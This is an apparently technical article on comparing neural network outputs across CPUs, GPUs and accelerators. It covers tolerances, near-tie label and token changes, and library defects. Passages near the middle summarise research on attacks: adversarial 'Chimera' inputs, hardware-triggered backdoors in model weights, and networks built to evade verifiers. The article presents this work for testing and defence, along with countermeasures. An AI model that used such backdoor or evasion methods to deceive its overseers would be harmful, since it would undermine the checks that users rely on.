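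The other is Chait's image-compressing network, whose CPU and GPU outputs differed by up to 0.00034. A respondent attributed this to rounding. The difference would count as a disagreement under PyTorch's float32 default unless the output were above about 250, but it would be within all the looser limits.

A limit of 0.0004 would sort these two cases correctly, but only by luck. With a variance of 0.3 instead of 1, the batch normalisation bug changes an output of 1 by 0.00016. That is less than the deviation in Chait's network, so any limit low enough to catch the bug would also flag the network.

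The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of elements compared. Suppose a correct kernel exceeds the tolerance on one element in a million. Comparing a classifier's 1,000 outputs would then raise a false alarm on about one image in 1,000, while comparing a layer with 51 million elements would raise one practically every time. A tolerance that works for a model's final output can therefore be too tight for its intermediate layers.

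How much an operator's deviation matters also depends on the operators after it. In one of SORT's examples, the CPU and GPU results of *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values within each input, differed by 0.000023, which was within the limit. After a linear layer processed those results, the difference was 0.17. To magnify the difference 7,500 times, the absolute values of the weights behind at least one output would have to add up to about 7,500, unless the linear layer added rounding errors of its own. SORT draws its weights at random from the recorded range, which probably gives far more large weights than a trained network has. The example still shows that a limit for single operators cannot guarantee a small deviation at the end of a model.

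CRADLE avoided a limit on each number by measuring distance from the correct label, but its thresholds still needed tuning.

### How developers choose limits and later change them

Xie and colleagues cite *A Study of Oracle Approximations in Testing Deep Learning Libraries*, in which Nejadgholi and Yang examined the Python tests of TensorFlow, PyTorch, Theano and Keras as they stood in late 2018. The share of checks that accepted an approximate result ranged from 5% in PyTorch to 25% in Keras.

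They then examined a random sample of these approximate checks by hand. Developers had replaced the default tolerance in 67% of the sampled checks in PyTorch, 65% in TensorFlow and 57% in Keras, but only 6% in Theano. In another 2–8%, the tolerance depended on the number format or the device at run time. Most developers outside Theano evidently found the default unsuitable for their operator.

Nejadgholi and Yang read the commit history of one TensorFlow directory of operator tests to find out why limits change. Ten commits loosened a limit for reasons other than new hardware or number formats, and one tightened a limit. Many commit messages mentioned *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

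For these cases they defined a *safe margin*, which is how much of the tolerance a result leaves unused:

safe margin = (atol + rtol · |expected|) − |actual − expected|

A test fails when its margin is negative. One of the loosened tests had many negative margins in ten runs before the change and none in ten runs after it. That test checked the mean and spread of random samples, so the variation came from chance rather than rounding, and the looser limit was probably right.

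When TensorFlow's developers added a GPU kernel for the matrix determinant, they raised atol in its test from 0.000001 to 0.00005. They made the change in a function that the test uses on any machine, so the fiftyfold looser limit probably applied to the CPU kernel too. A separate limit for each device would have avoided this.

A limit can also become too tight without any change to the code under test. TensorFlow's tests of recurrent networks used Keras's output as the expected result, and TensorFlow's developers had to loosen the limit after an update to Keras.

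PyTorch developers have also loosened the limits in GPU tests. In *Relaxes tolerance on ROCm test_noncontiguous_samples_matmul*, a matrix multiplication on an AMD GPU gave −1.4584608 where the test expected −1.4584731. The difference of 0.0000123 was 3% over the default limit and affected one element out of ten. The developers raised the absolute tolerance (atol) tenfold. For Apple's GPUs, PyTorch's *[MPS] Fix the crash in huberloss with Float16* created a list of operators that get looser limits in 16-bit tests, and described this as fixing "correctness issues". Only the test changed for those operators, so any fault in them would remain.

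Ten loosened limits and one tightened is a small count from one directory, but the imbalance is easy to explain. Developers change a limit that is too tight because it interrupts their work, but a limit that is too loose never causes a failure that would prompt them to change it. Over the years, a test suite can therefore become less sensitive without anyone intending it.

### Fitting the limit to the comparison

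PyTorch's developers have also avoided loosening the limit in some cases. Some tests of the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into three simpler ones, failed when they compared float32 results from the CPU and the GPU. In *Relax some linalg test tolerances*, the developers switched the CPU side to float64. This makes the CPU result nearly exact, so rounding can explain a difference of at most about e instead of 2e. However, the tests no longer run the CPU's float32 kernel.

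Multiplying matching pairs of this decomposition's vectors by −1 also gives an equally valid result. PyTorch's CPU–GPU test therefore processes such outputs before comparing them. Otherwise, two correct kernels could return 0.7 and −0.7, and the difference would exceed any reasonable tolerance.

Another PyTorch test compares operators with simpler versions of them written in Python. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the test recalculates the result in float64 and fails only if the Python version is further from that result than the operator is.

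For a whole model, a tester can run a few hundred ordinary inputs on both devices, record the largest deviation, and set the limit somewhat above it. The safe margin then shows how close each passing input came to failing. But if a defect affects every input, the recorded deviation would include its effect, and the new limit would accept it. Comparing both devices' results with a float64 run before setting the limit reduces this risk.

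### What a thousandfold looser limit changed

Li's study of vision models on CPU, GPU and compiled code shows the effect of changing only the tolerance. It compared the numbers in the output, the outputs of intermediate layers (for selected models only), and results that matter to a user, such as the top label or the accuracy of the detected objects.

Li ran the 168 comparisons at four values of atol and kept rtol at 0.00001.

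| atol | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 | 48 |
| 0.00001 | 120 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | 120 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 124 | 44 |

These rows add up to the study's total of 672 checks, of which 484 passed. The tightest setting accounts for only 48 of the 188 failures, about a quarter, although Li writes that most failures occur there. Only 4 comparisons that failed at tighter limits passed at the loosest one, so small numerical differences are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

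Because rtol was fixed, however, the limit rose by a smaller proportion for larger outputs. An object detector's output includes positions in pixels. For a position of 500, the limit rose only from 0.005 to 0.006 over the whole range, so rounding could have caused some detector failures at every setting. For a classifier's logit of 10, the limit rose elevenfold, so most classifier tests that failed because of rounding should have begun to pass.

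Li lists the ordering of results and missing support for some operators as the main causes of the failures, which also suggests that rounding was not a main cause. Missing operators produce errors, which count as failures at any tolerance. The printed program moves one model between devices, and it loads trained weights only if the settings specify an existing file. The sample settings for the classifier ResNet18 don't specify one, so that network would run with random weights and produce meaningless labels. Li also does not explain how 19 models on two targets led to 168 comparisons, which is not a multiple of 38.

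An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a score. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Li found that the CPU and the other runs sometimes ordered the candidate boxes differently, although the numbers differed by no more than 0.00001.

For example, suppose two overlapping boxes both score 0.9, with left edges at 100 and 112 pixels. If the CPU selects the first box and the GPU selects the second, NMS deletes the other box on each device. The final outputs then differ by 12 pixels, more than any tolerance in this section allows, even though all the kernels before NMS gave nearly identical results on both devices. If the boxes did not overlap, both devices would keep both boxes but in a different order, and an element-wise comparison would still find a 12-pixel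 difference.

Li fixed this by sorting the boxes by score, then left edge, then top edge before running NMS. The final detections then agreed. Li shows this for one image and does not say how many images the problem affected.

Sorting this way only breaks exact ties. If rounding gives the two boxes scores of 0.9000001 and 0.9000000 on the CPU and the reverse on the GPU, the sort still orders them differently on the two devices. To avoid this, a tester can compare the candidate boxes before NMS, where the numbers are still close, and test NMS separately by giving both devices the same saved list of boxes.

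## Changed labels and changed words without a defect

When two boxes have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can make an object detector keep a different one. Similarly, a classifier reports the class with the highest score, and a language model usually writes one of the words with the highest scores. If "cat" and "dog" have nearly equal scores, a deviation in the sixth decimal place can change the label from one to the other. The changed label is easier to notice than the deviation, but it doesn't prove that there is a bug.

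### Two nearly equal scores

Suppose a classifier gives these logits for one picture, and all its other classes score far lower:

| Device | Cat | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 8.000001 | 8.000000 | cat |
| GPU | 8.000000 | 8.000001 | dog |

Float32 numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, so each logit has moved by a single step, or about one part in eight million. PyTorch's default float32 tolerance allows a difference of 0.00002 at this size. The results pass a test that compares logits but fail one that compares labels.

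The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. If no logit differs between the devices by more than d, the gap between any two logits changes by at most 2d, so a picture with a margin above 2d keeps its label. With d = 0.00002, only pictures with a margin of 0.00004 or less can change label.

Comparing labels amounts to comparing logits with a tolerance that varies from image to image, and is too lenient for most images and too strict for a few. If the margin between the two largest logits is 12, a defect can move every logit by 5 without changing the label, whereas ordinary rounding can change the label if the margin is 0.000001.

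CRADLE's class-based distance can also raise an alarm when there is no defect. If the correct class and another class nearly tie for first place, rounding can put the correct class first in one library and second in the other, and that difference alone reaches CRADLE's alarm threshold.

### Ordinary photographs on different GPUs

How often near-ties change a label depends on how many natural inputs have tiny margins. In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers on 5,500 ImageNet pictures. They used the compiler Apache TVM to build the code for four GPUs, ranging from an NVIDIA server card to the Arm chip on a small development board. No labels changed when they switched GPUs or compiler optimisation levels, even at the setting that lets the compiler break IEEE 754 rules for speed.

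Finding no changes in 5,500 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,800. The experiment also had no CPU run, and the same compiler generated the code for every device. A comparison in PyTorch would be between oneDNN's convolutions and cuDNN's, which may differ by more. The result fits the Raspberry Pi experiment described earlier, in which a different set of float32 kernels changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the labels.

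### Models converted between frameworks

Louloudakis and colleagues also converted each model between PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. The results were far worse than in their comparison of devices. Of 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 10 left every label unchanged and 15 changed some labels. In 11 of those 15, more than 35% of the labels changed. Converting ResNet101 from TensorFlow Lite to Keras changed every label.

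Such numbers arose because conversion had changed the model itself. Near-ties can't explain them, because few pictures have margins that small. Louloudakis and colleagues examined one of the milder cases, in which converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changed 4% of the labels. The weights of the two versions differed by 0.0003 on average and by up to 0.011. Putting the original weights into the converted model removed all the differences.

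The suspected cause in 2023 was that the converter had copied the weights incorrectly. Louloudakis's doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (2025), gives a different cause. The converter had quantised the weights by default, without a warning, and a further conversion step had then mishandled the model. Louloudakis also built a tool that compares the inputs, structure and weights of the original and converted models and repairs the differences. It fixed 93% of the faulty conversions from the 2023 experiments.

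We can infer a faulty kernel from a disagreement only if both runs carry out the same task, and here they did not. A CPU–GPU test can have the same problem if one script loads a quantised copy of the model.

The labels are a poor guide to the cause of a change. In the InceptionV3 case, the same conversion changed one picture's label from "wallet" to "purse", which looks like a near-tie between similar objects, and another's from "black grouse" to "bee", which looks like a serious fault.

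### Pictures that split correct libraries

Two correct implementations place the border between "cat" and "dog" in slightly different positions, so an image that falls between the two borders gets a different label from each. Such images are rare among ordinary photographs, but an attacker can search for them.

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) use the term *Chimera examples* for inputs that a model labels differently depending on which library does the matrix multiplication. They ran the same PyTorch models with five CPU libraries (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel's MKL and Apple's Accelerate) and one library for NVIDIA GPUs, cuBLAS. For each pair of libraries, they started from up to 1,024 test images and searched near each one for a Chimera example. The result had to be a valid picture with ordinary 8-bit pixels, which rules out adjustments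 smaller than one brightness level.

The table gives the share of searches that succeeded.

| Model and images | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| Small convolutional network, tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| EfficientNetV2-S, photographs (ImageNet) | 27–44% | 100% |

A rate of 100% means that for each of the 128 ImageNet pictures tried, the search found at least one image that the two libraries label differently. These figures are not the share of photographs on which a CPU and a GPU disagree.

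The jump in the right-hand column comes from convolution. The clothing network has no convolutions, and its rates are about the same in both columns. In the other two models, PyTorch appears to use one convolution routine for all the CPU libraries, so those libraries differ only in the remaining layers. The GPU runs a separate convolution routine, which adds many more roundings.

Reduced precision may also have contributed to the gap between CPU and GPU results. The GPU was an RTX 3090, which supports TF32, and PyTorch allows TF32 for convolutions by default. Möller and colleagues report using 32-bit floats throughout but do not mention this setting. If TF32 was on, part of the gap came from its lower precision and not from the order of addition.

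They also measured how far each conflict extends by adding small random changes to the images they had found. Between two CPU libraries, the conflict rarely survived changes of more than 100 float32 steps. Between a CPU library and the GPU on CIFAR-10, it could survive changes of 100,000 steps. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, 100,000 steps is about 0.006, more than one 8-bit brightness level (1/255, or about 0.004), while 100 steps is less than a six-hundredth of a level. This difference probably helps explain why searches limited to valid pictures succeed much more often against the GPU.

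A changed label does not prove that a library has a defect, even when the same image produces it every time. The BLAS standard does not specify the order of addition, and all six libraries are in ordinary use.

### A secret nudge as a defence

Möller and colleagues propose adding a small amount of noise to every input before it reaches the model. They compute the noise from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise and the model's answer is repeatable. An attacker who does not know the key can't aim at a strip narrower than the noise.

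On CIFAR-10, adding noise as large as the widest measured conflicts cut the success rate of the search from 95% to zero for CPU–GPU pairs and from 18% to 0.7% for two CPU libraries. The noise did not reduce the models' accuracy. The paper does not report a test of this defence on ImageNet, where the attack had worked best against the GPU.

Training a model to resist manipulated images, the usual defense against such attacks, worked less well. It cut the attack's success rate by 30–40%, and a longer search recovered some of that loss.

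The noise makes it hard to cause conflicts deliberately, but the libraries can still give different results, because an ordinary picture can fall between their decision boundaries after the noise is added. A tester comparing two devices on a model with this defence also has to use the same key on both, or the inputs will differ.

### Models that depend on the hardware

An attacker can also alter the model instead of the picture. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, slightly changed the weights of image classifiers so that one chosen picture got the right label on one NVIDIA GPU and a wrong label on another. They tested five set-ups from three generations of GPU, but no CPUs. In float32, the attack worked in at least 94% of attempts on average, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

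The method failed completely in one case, because a whole A100 and an A100 divided into virtual parts gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18, leaving no deviation to exploit.

To find where the label changed, Möller and colleagues ran the first layers on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another GPU and ran the remaining layers there. In a vision transformer, an image classifier built on attention, most of the change came from the first layer, which is its only convolution. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, small deviations rose and fell from layer to layer until their sum was large enough to change the label, so no single layer was at fault.

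Changing the batch size removed some backdoors and had no effect on others. Switching to mixed precision cut the success rate to 10–25%. A little extra training on clean data was the most effective countermeasure. After a single step, 6% of the backdoors still worked in the vision transformer and fewer than 1% in the other two models.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given one. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that existing verifiers prove statements about the network in exact arithmetic. The network that people run rounds its results, and the order of rounding depends on the hardware and software.

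To show that the difference matters, they added a few neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. The extra neurons compute a sum whose rounded value depends on the order of addition, and the result decides whether the network reads digits normally or mislabels them. This is the accuracy of one such network in PyTorch and in Flux, a library for the programming language Julia:

| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
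|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In PyTorch, the CPU and GPU runs score the same with one image at a time but differ on almost every image with ten at a time. The weights are the same in all eight cells, and this result can occur without a defect in any kernel.

Accuracy is also a misleading guide to which device is right. In exact arithmetic, this network mislabels the digits. Some runs score 98.11% because rounding gives zero for a sum that should be nonzero, so the device that seems to work is further from the specified answer.

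Comparing logits instead of labels would not help here, because the logits also differ widely. Rounding can change this network's output so much that no tolerance would be useful. A tester would have to compare the layers one by one to find that the large difference starts in a sum whose terms cancel.

Another of their networks scores 0.11% in float32 and 98.11% in float64, so repeating a suspicious test in float64 would give a different result without showing which device is at fault.

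Szász and colleagues tested their networks with eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten set-ups caught the hidden behaviour in the network shown in the table, but missed it in the network that reacts to the number format and in another that reacts to the order of addition. The network that reacts to the order of addition did not misbehave in any of the eight environments, so that danger is theoretical for now. The number format is a practical problem because people routinely check a network in one format and run it in another.

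They offer no sound verifier of their own, but expect that one would have to assume a particular environment and follow its exact order of operations and rounding rules.

### What to do with a changed label

A tester who finds a changed label can check whether a near-tie explains it by measuring how much the gap between the two classes' scores changes from one device to the other. Suppose this gap changes by about 0.00002 on a few hundred ordinary pictures. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.00001 on the CPU and trails it by 0.000008 on the GPU, the gap has changed by 0.000018, which is about the usual amount, so there is nothing to report. If "cat" leads by 2.1 on the CPU and trails by 0.4 on the GPU, the gap has changed by 2.5, which is more than 100,000 times the usual amount and worth investigating, whatever the labels are.

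Rounding changes labels only where margins are tiny, so if 35% of a model's labels on ordinary inputs change, the cause is almost certainly something else, such as a bad conversion, a set-up error or a defect.

A backdoor of this kind is a security risk even though every kernel meets its specification. If a company checks a model on its developers' machines and then runs it on a different GPU in production, the backdoor can pass the check and still work on customers' data. Since there is no kernel to repair, the company can instead check the model on the same hardware, software and batch size that it will use in production, or train it a little further before using it.

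### One changed word

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. In *greedy decoding* it always picks the token with the highest logit, so two runs should give the same text.

Each generated token is another chance for a near-tie that the CPU and GPU resolve differently. Suppose that after "The test failed", the logits for "because" and "since" are nearly equal, and the CPU writes "because" while the GPU writes "since". From the next token on, the devices are continuing different sentences. Their logits may differ by 5 or 10, but this isn't evidence of a defect because the inputs are different. Counting how many later words match doesn't help either, and a single inserted word would shift all the words after it out of position.

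A long answer is likely to differ somewhere between CPU and GPU even if each token rarely does. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing, a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one difference.

Cooper and colleagues measured how common near-ties are in greedy decoding. Across 2.6 million tokens from three language models, the median margin ranged from 4 to 19, so the typical choice was not close. But the margin was below 0.1 in about 1% of positions and below 0.001 in about one in 10,000. In this range, the number of positions below a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin. Reducing the deviations tenfold therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement removes them all.

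They then ran the models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100, using questions from four mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows how much the margin typically changed between two GPU types and how many questions produced different text on at least one of the three.

| Arithmetic | Median change in margin | Questions with different text |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, the models' usual format | 0.063 | 31–100% |
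| float32, NVIDIA's matrix routines | 0.00002–0.00004 | 0–0.5% |
| float32, linear layers with a fixed order of addition | 0 to 0.000008 | 0–0.08% |

A rough calculation links the columns. If about 10% of positions fall within each unit of margin near zero, 0.63% of all positions have a margin below 0.063. A change in the margin can reverse the order only if it goes in the right direction, so about half of these tokens change, or 0.3% of all tokens. A text of 300 tokens then has about a 60% chance of differing, and one of 1,000 tokens about 96%. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation with the measured distributions. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the observed rates, which is good agreement for rates that ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

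The margins at the points where the texts first diverged support the same explanation. The median margin was 0.125 in bfloat16 and between 0.00001 and 0.00007 in float32 with NVIDIA's routines. If a defect had caused the changes, there would be no reason for them to cluster where the margins were smallest.

The last row of the table has one changed token left. The two best candidates for it had exactly equal logits on the H100, and the program broke the tie by choosing the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. On the other two GPUs, their logits differed by 0.0000038. The numerical difference between the GPUs started in the first attention layer, at about 0.00000006. The final answer to the question was the same on all three GPUs.

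Cooper and colleagues also found a set-up error that looked like a hardware difference. The template for Llama 3.2, one of their models, inserts the current date into the prompt. The prompts therefore changed partway through runs that crossed midnight, which changed up to 37.6% of the texts. They used a fixed date for all the reported experiments.

### Feeding both devices the same text

Testers can prevent the texts from diverging by using *teacher forcing*. They feed the same text to both devices and record the logits at each position, regardless of which token each device ranks highest. Every position remains comparable, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 comparisons. Testers can then apply an ordinary tolerance to the logits and check the margin wherever the top-ranked tokens differ.

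The saved text can come from one of the devices or from a book. If it comes from the GPU, the model runs on the kind of text it would actually produce.

The way the tester feeds in the saved text also affects which kernels are tested. A language model processes its prompt in one pass, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer token by token. The two modes use matrices of different shapes, and libraries often use different kernels for them. Feeding in the whole saved text in one pass is fast, but it tests the kernels used for prompts. To test the kernels used for generation, the tester has to feed in the saved tokens one at a time, instead of the tokens the model generates.

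### Batch size and software

Two runs on the same GPU can also produce different text. In Cooper and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, up to 25% of the comparisons between runs on the same GPU showed a difference. The runs used different random seeds, which should not affect greedy decoding, but they also grouped the questions into different batches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts.

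Cankaya used teacher forcing to keep one prompt fixed while varying the number of other prompts in its batch. Adding prompts usually changed the fixed prompt's results, but the content of the added prompts never did. This is consistent with the library choosing its routine based on the batch's shape. When the model processed a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens in one pass, the differences between batch sizes disappeared. When it generated text token by token, some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew.

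Cankaya also ranked the causes of deviations by size. Number format and quantisation had the largest effect, followed by the software that computes attention and then the type of GPU. Batch size and how the work is split across several GPUs ranked lower. A tester who changes the attention software and the device in the same run may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the software.

### Checking text statistically

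Customers of a hosted language model often can't reproduce the provider's output bit for bit because they don't know its GPUs or batch sizes. Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates rounding differences but detects systematic changes. It also works when the model picks tokens at random, as most chat services do.

Many programs pick a random token by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. A checker that knows the seed can recreate the random numbers, run a trusted copy of the model on the provider's text, and find which token that copy would have picked at each position.

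Suppose the trusted copy computes totals of 5.30 for "since" and 5.29 for "because". If the provider's text has "since", the score for that position is 0. If it has "because", the score is the gap of 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has "banana", with a total of −2.90, the score is 8.20. The check caps very large scores so that a few do not dominate the average, which is taken over many tokens.

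More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly between honest runs and the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much the rest normally vary by running three models on two types of GPU, with the work split in different ways. They then tested whether their check could detect deliberate changes, using about a million tokens per configuration. With 300 tokens, it separated a model with weights quantised to 4 bits from an honest one almost perfectly. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens for a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits.

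It also detected a simulated bug that, 1% of the time, ignored the logits and picked at random from the most likely tokens. But for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, fault-free runs on different GPUs varied so much that the basic check missed the smallest faults, including a version of this bug that picked only between the top two tokens. These faults were detected when the checker and the provider used the same GPU type and software, or when the score gave more weight to rare large gaps.

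Deciding which runs count as honest takes judgement, as does choosing a tolerance. For Qwen3-30B, a different software package, Hugging Face's, deviated from the trusted copy about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group and reported it separately. Including it would have made the check too loose to catch the 8-bit memory.

A matching token provides no direct evidence about the calculation that produced it, and an unchanged label provides little. A second version of the check therefore compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers. It needed 2 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights, while the first version needed 300. This is a strong reason for testers with access to both devices to compare numbers instead of words.

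Karvonen and colleagues compared GPUs with GPUs. The same procedure could use a CPU as the trusted copy, but the tester would first have to measure how much CPU and GPU results differ when neither run has a defect.

### Repeating a run bit for bit

A statistical check may be unnecessary where the conditions are known. Cankaya repeated runs of unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-identical results whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs stayed the same. This held for different physical cards of the same type at two cloud companies, without PyTorch's settings for deterministic results. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 did not change the results on an A100, though moving from 11.8 to 12.1 had.

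The exception was a routine for some models quantised to whole numbers. In this routine, many parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the result varied from run to run. Running the same model with another routine made the result repeatable.

If a repeated GPU run gives exactly the same logits, the remaining deviation from the CPU is a fixed property of the two set-ups, and testers can study it on the same input as often as they need.

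Cankaya proposes checking a provider's claims by repeating a random sample of its work. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one false record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works because the rerun must match exactly, so a single wrong bit exposes a false record. When a CPU and a GPU run their normal kernels, the formula gives only the chance that the sample includes an affected input, and the tester must still distinguish that input's deviation from rounding.

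## What disagreements between devices turn out to be

Rounding and near-ties explain many differences between CPU and GPU results, but not all of them. Sometimes one device returns zeros where the other returns NaN, or stops with an error where the other returns a number. Such a disagreement points to a defect only if the operator's specification allows just one result.

That premise can fail in two ways. First, a specification may allow several results. For example, sorting (2, 1, 2) gives (1, 2, 2), but either of the two 2s may come first. If two devices order them differently, both have used a *permitted freedom*. Second, a specification may not cover an input, such as dividing a whole number by zero. This is a *gap in the specification*, and neither device's answer is right or wrong.

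### One hundred thousand models on five accelerators

Wen and colleagues collected a large number of disagreements and sorted them. They compared accelerators from five makers with each other, not with a CPU, and used an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, as the reference.

They started from about 170,000 PyTorch models on model-sharing sites, kept the 3,711 with distinct architectures, and added 300 code repositories linked to research papers. They recorded every operator call that passed through PyTorch's dispatcher to get a graph of each model's steps. A program then cut random pieces out of these graphs and joined them into new models of about 1,000 operators each. When one piece's output did not fit the next piece's input, the program shortened the output or padded it with constants. It also swapped some operators for similar ones.

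The program generated 100,000 models in 17 minutes, but running them took between 277 hours on the Apple chip and 412 on Huawei's. The inputs were random fractions between 0 and 1 and random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Many operators use whole numbers as positions in an array, and larger numbers would often have pointed past the end of the array.

Of the 100,000 models, 87,840 ran on all five devices. Wen and colleagues compared these models' outputs with those from the H200, used CRADLE's localisation method to trace differences to an operator, and examined a sample by hand.

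| Accelerator | Operators with hardware support | Models that disagreed with the H200 | Issues counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 488 | (reference) | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% | 13 |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% | 11 |

The issues in the last column add up to 32, or 39 with the seven flaws found in PyTorch itself. The paper's abstract gives 40.

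### What the percentages depend on

The Apple figure conflicts with another number in the paper. For a later experiment, Wen and colleagues used the 77,291 models that agreed on every device. If 14.1% of the 87,840 models disagreed on the Apple chip, at most 75,455 could have agreed everywhere.

The way the program joined the pieces may also have raised Apple's rate. One of the faulty Apple operators was `pad`, which goes wrong when it adds more than a certain number of elements (65,536 for a one-dimensional array). Ordinary models rarely add that much padding, but the program used `pad` whenever a piece's output was too small, so the same fault could have appeared in many of the generated models.

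The random inputs matter too. If a network has layers 512 numbers wide and all its weights are random fractions between 0 and 1, each layer multiplies the values by about 256. Without rescaling, they exceed the float32 range at the 17th layer. Trained networks keep their values in a moderate range, so a test like this probably produces infinities and NaNs far more often than real use does.

Wen and colleagues do not report how many disagreements each cause produced, so the share of the 5.1% and 14.1% disagreement rates that comes from defects is unknown.

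Because the H200 is the reference, an NVIDIA error counts against the other four makers. Such an error would also make AMD's chip disagree, unless AMD's kernel had the same error, but AMD's chip disagreed on only 0.2% of the models. NVIDIA's errors therefore cannot explain much of the Huawei and Apple figures.

### Wrong results above a size limit

The `pad` fault is a clear defect. Padding (1, 2, 3) with zeros should give 1, 2, 3 followed by zeros, but above the limit, Apple's version overwrote some existing elements with corrupted data. The specification determines every element of the output, and the operator only copies numbers, so rounding can't explain any difference.

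Comparisons with a CPU have exposed similar faults on NVIDIA GPUs. PyTorch's *Workaround for cublas bug for 45724 (#46001)* deals with a fault in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, that occurred when it multiplied a very large batch of 16-bit matrices on one family of GPUs, which includes the V100. The workaround splits the batch into groups of at most 64,512 matrices, just below 2¹⁶ (65,536). PyTorch no longer needs it from CUDA 11.2 onward.

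The developers also added a test that uses 65,537 matrices and compares the GPU's result with a CPU result computed in float32 and rounded to 16 bits. The test fills the output array with NaN before the GPU run, so any element the GPU doesn't write stays NaN and makes the test fail.

The thread *Bug of Conv3d on P100 GPU* reports a fault at the same limit. A script passed 70,000 random inputs through a three-dimensional convolution with a single weight. On a P100, the results matched the CPU's up to index 65,535 and were clearly wrong after it. The fault disappeared in the PyTorch build for CUDA 11.1. Nobody in the thread identified the cause, but a 16-bit counter in the GPU code is plausible, since 65,535 is the largest number that 16 bits can hold.

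Faults like these still occur. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* lists one in which matrix-vector multiplication could give wrong results on some recent GPUs if a dimension exceeded 3,145,680 (48 × 65,535). In another, results could be wrong if the spacing in bytes between a matrix's columns was too large for a signed 32-bit integer, which for float32 means more than about 537 million elements.

Library bugs in general often involve mishandled extremes. Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, attributed about 10% of 194 fixed bugs to corner cases. A CPU–GPU test with the usual batch of 32 images never reaches these limits, so a few runs with sizes just below and just above 65,536 are worth adding.

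In one report on PyTorch's forum, a network with seven inputs, five hidden values and one output gave matching results on both devices for about the first two million rows of a large dataset, and then the GPU returned noise. The user did not find the cause. Selecting slightly different rows made the error disappear. This also changed the number of rows, which would fit a size-limit fault, but that is only a guess. The script also ran the last ten rows on their own, which is a useful check for any such fault because a row's result should barely depend on how many rows come before it.

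### Faults that depend on what else the GPU is doing

Another fault on NVIDIA's list affected GPUs of the H200's generation from CUDA 12.8 to 13.2. Matrix multiplications that add their result to an existing matrix could return wrong numbers if other work was running on the GPU at the same time. A tester who runs one model on an otherwise idle GPU would not see this fault.

NVIDIA also fixed a routine that read memory outside its input matrices but still returned accurate results. In rare cases the read caused a crash. Otherwise, the outputs match, so comparing them can't reveal the defect.

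### Wrong number formats and missing shape checks

Wen and colleagues found a pooling operator on Huawei's chip that received 64-bit integers and returned unsigned 8-bit integers, which can only hold values from 0 to 255. Converting 300 to that format would typically produce 44. Values within that range stay the same, so a test that compares only values may pass. The change of format is a defect because the specification covers the output's format as well as its values.

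Most of the 13 faulty Huawei operators belong to the backward pass, which inference doesn't use, so fewer than half of them could affect a user who only runs inference.

The advice to repeat a suspicious test in float64 cannot be followed on every device. Apple's GPU backend raises an error when it receives float64 numbers, and most operators on Huawei's chip cannot handle them either. Some of Huawei's operators raise an error, but others silently convert the numbers to a lower precision. The errors are product limits, not defects. Silent conversion is worse because a tester who believes the second run used float64 may conclude that the deviation did not come from rounding.

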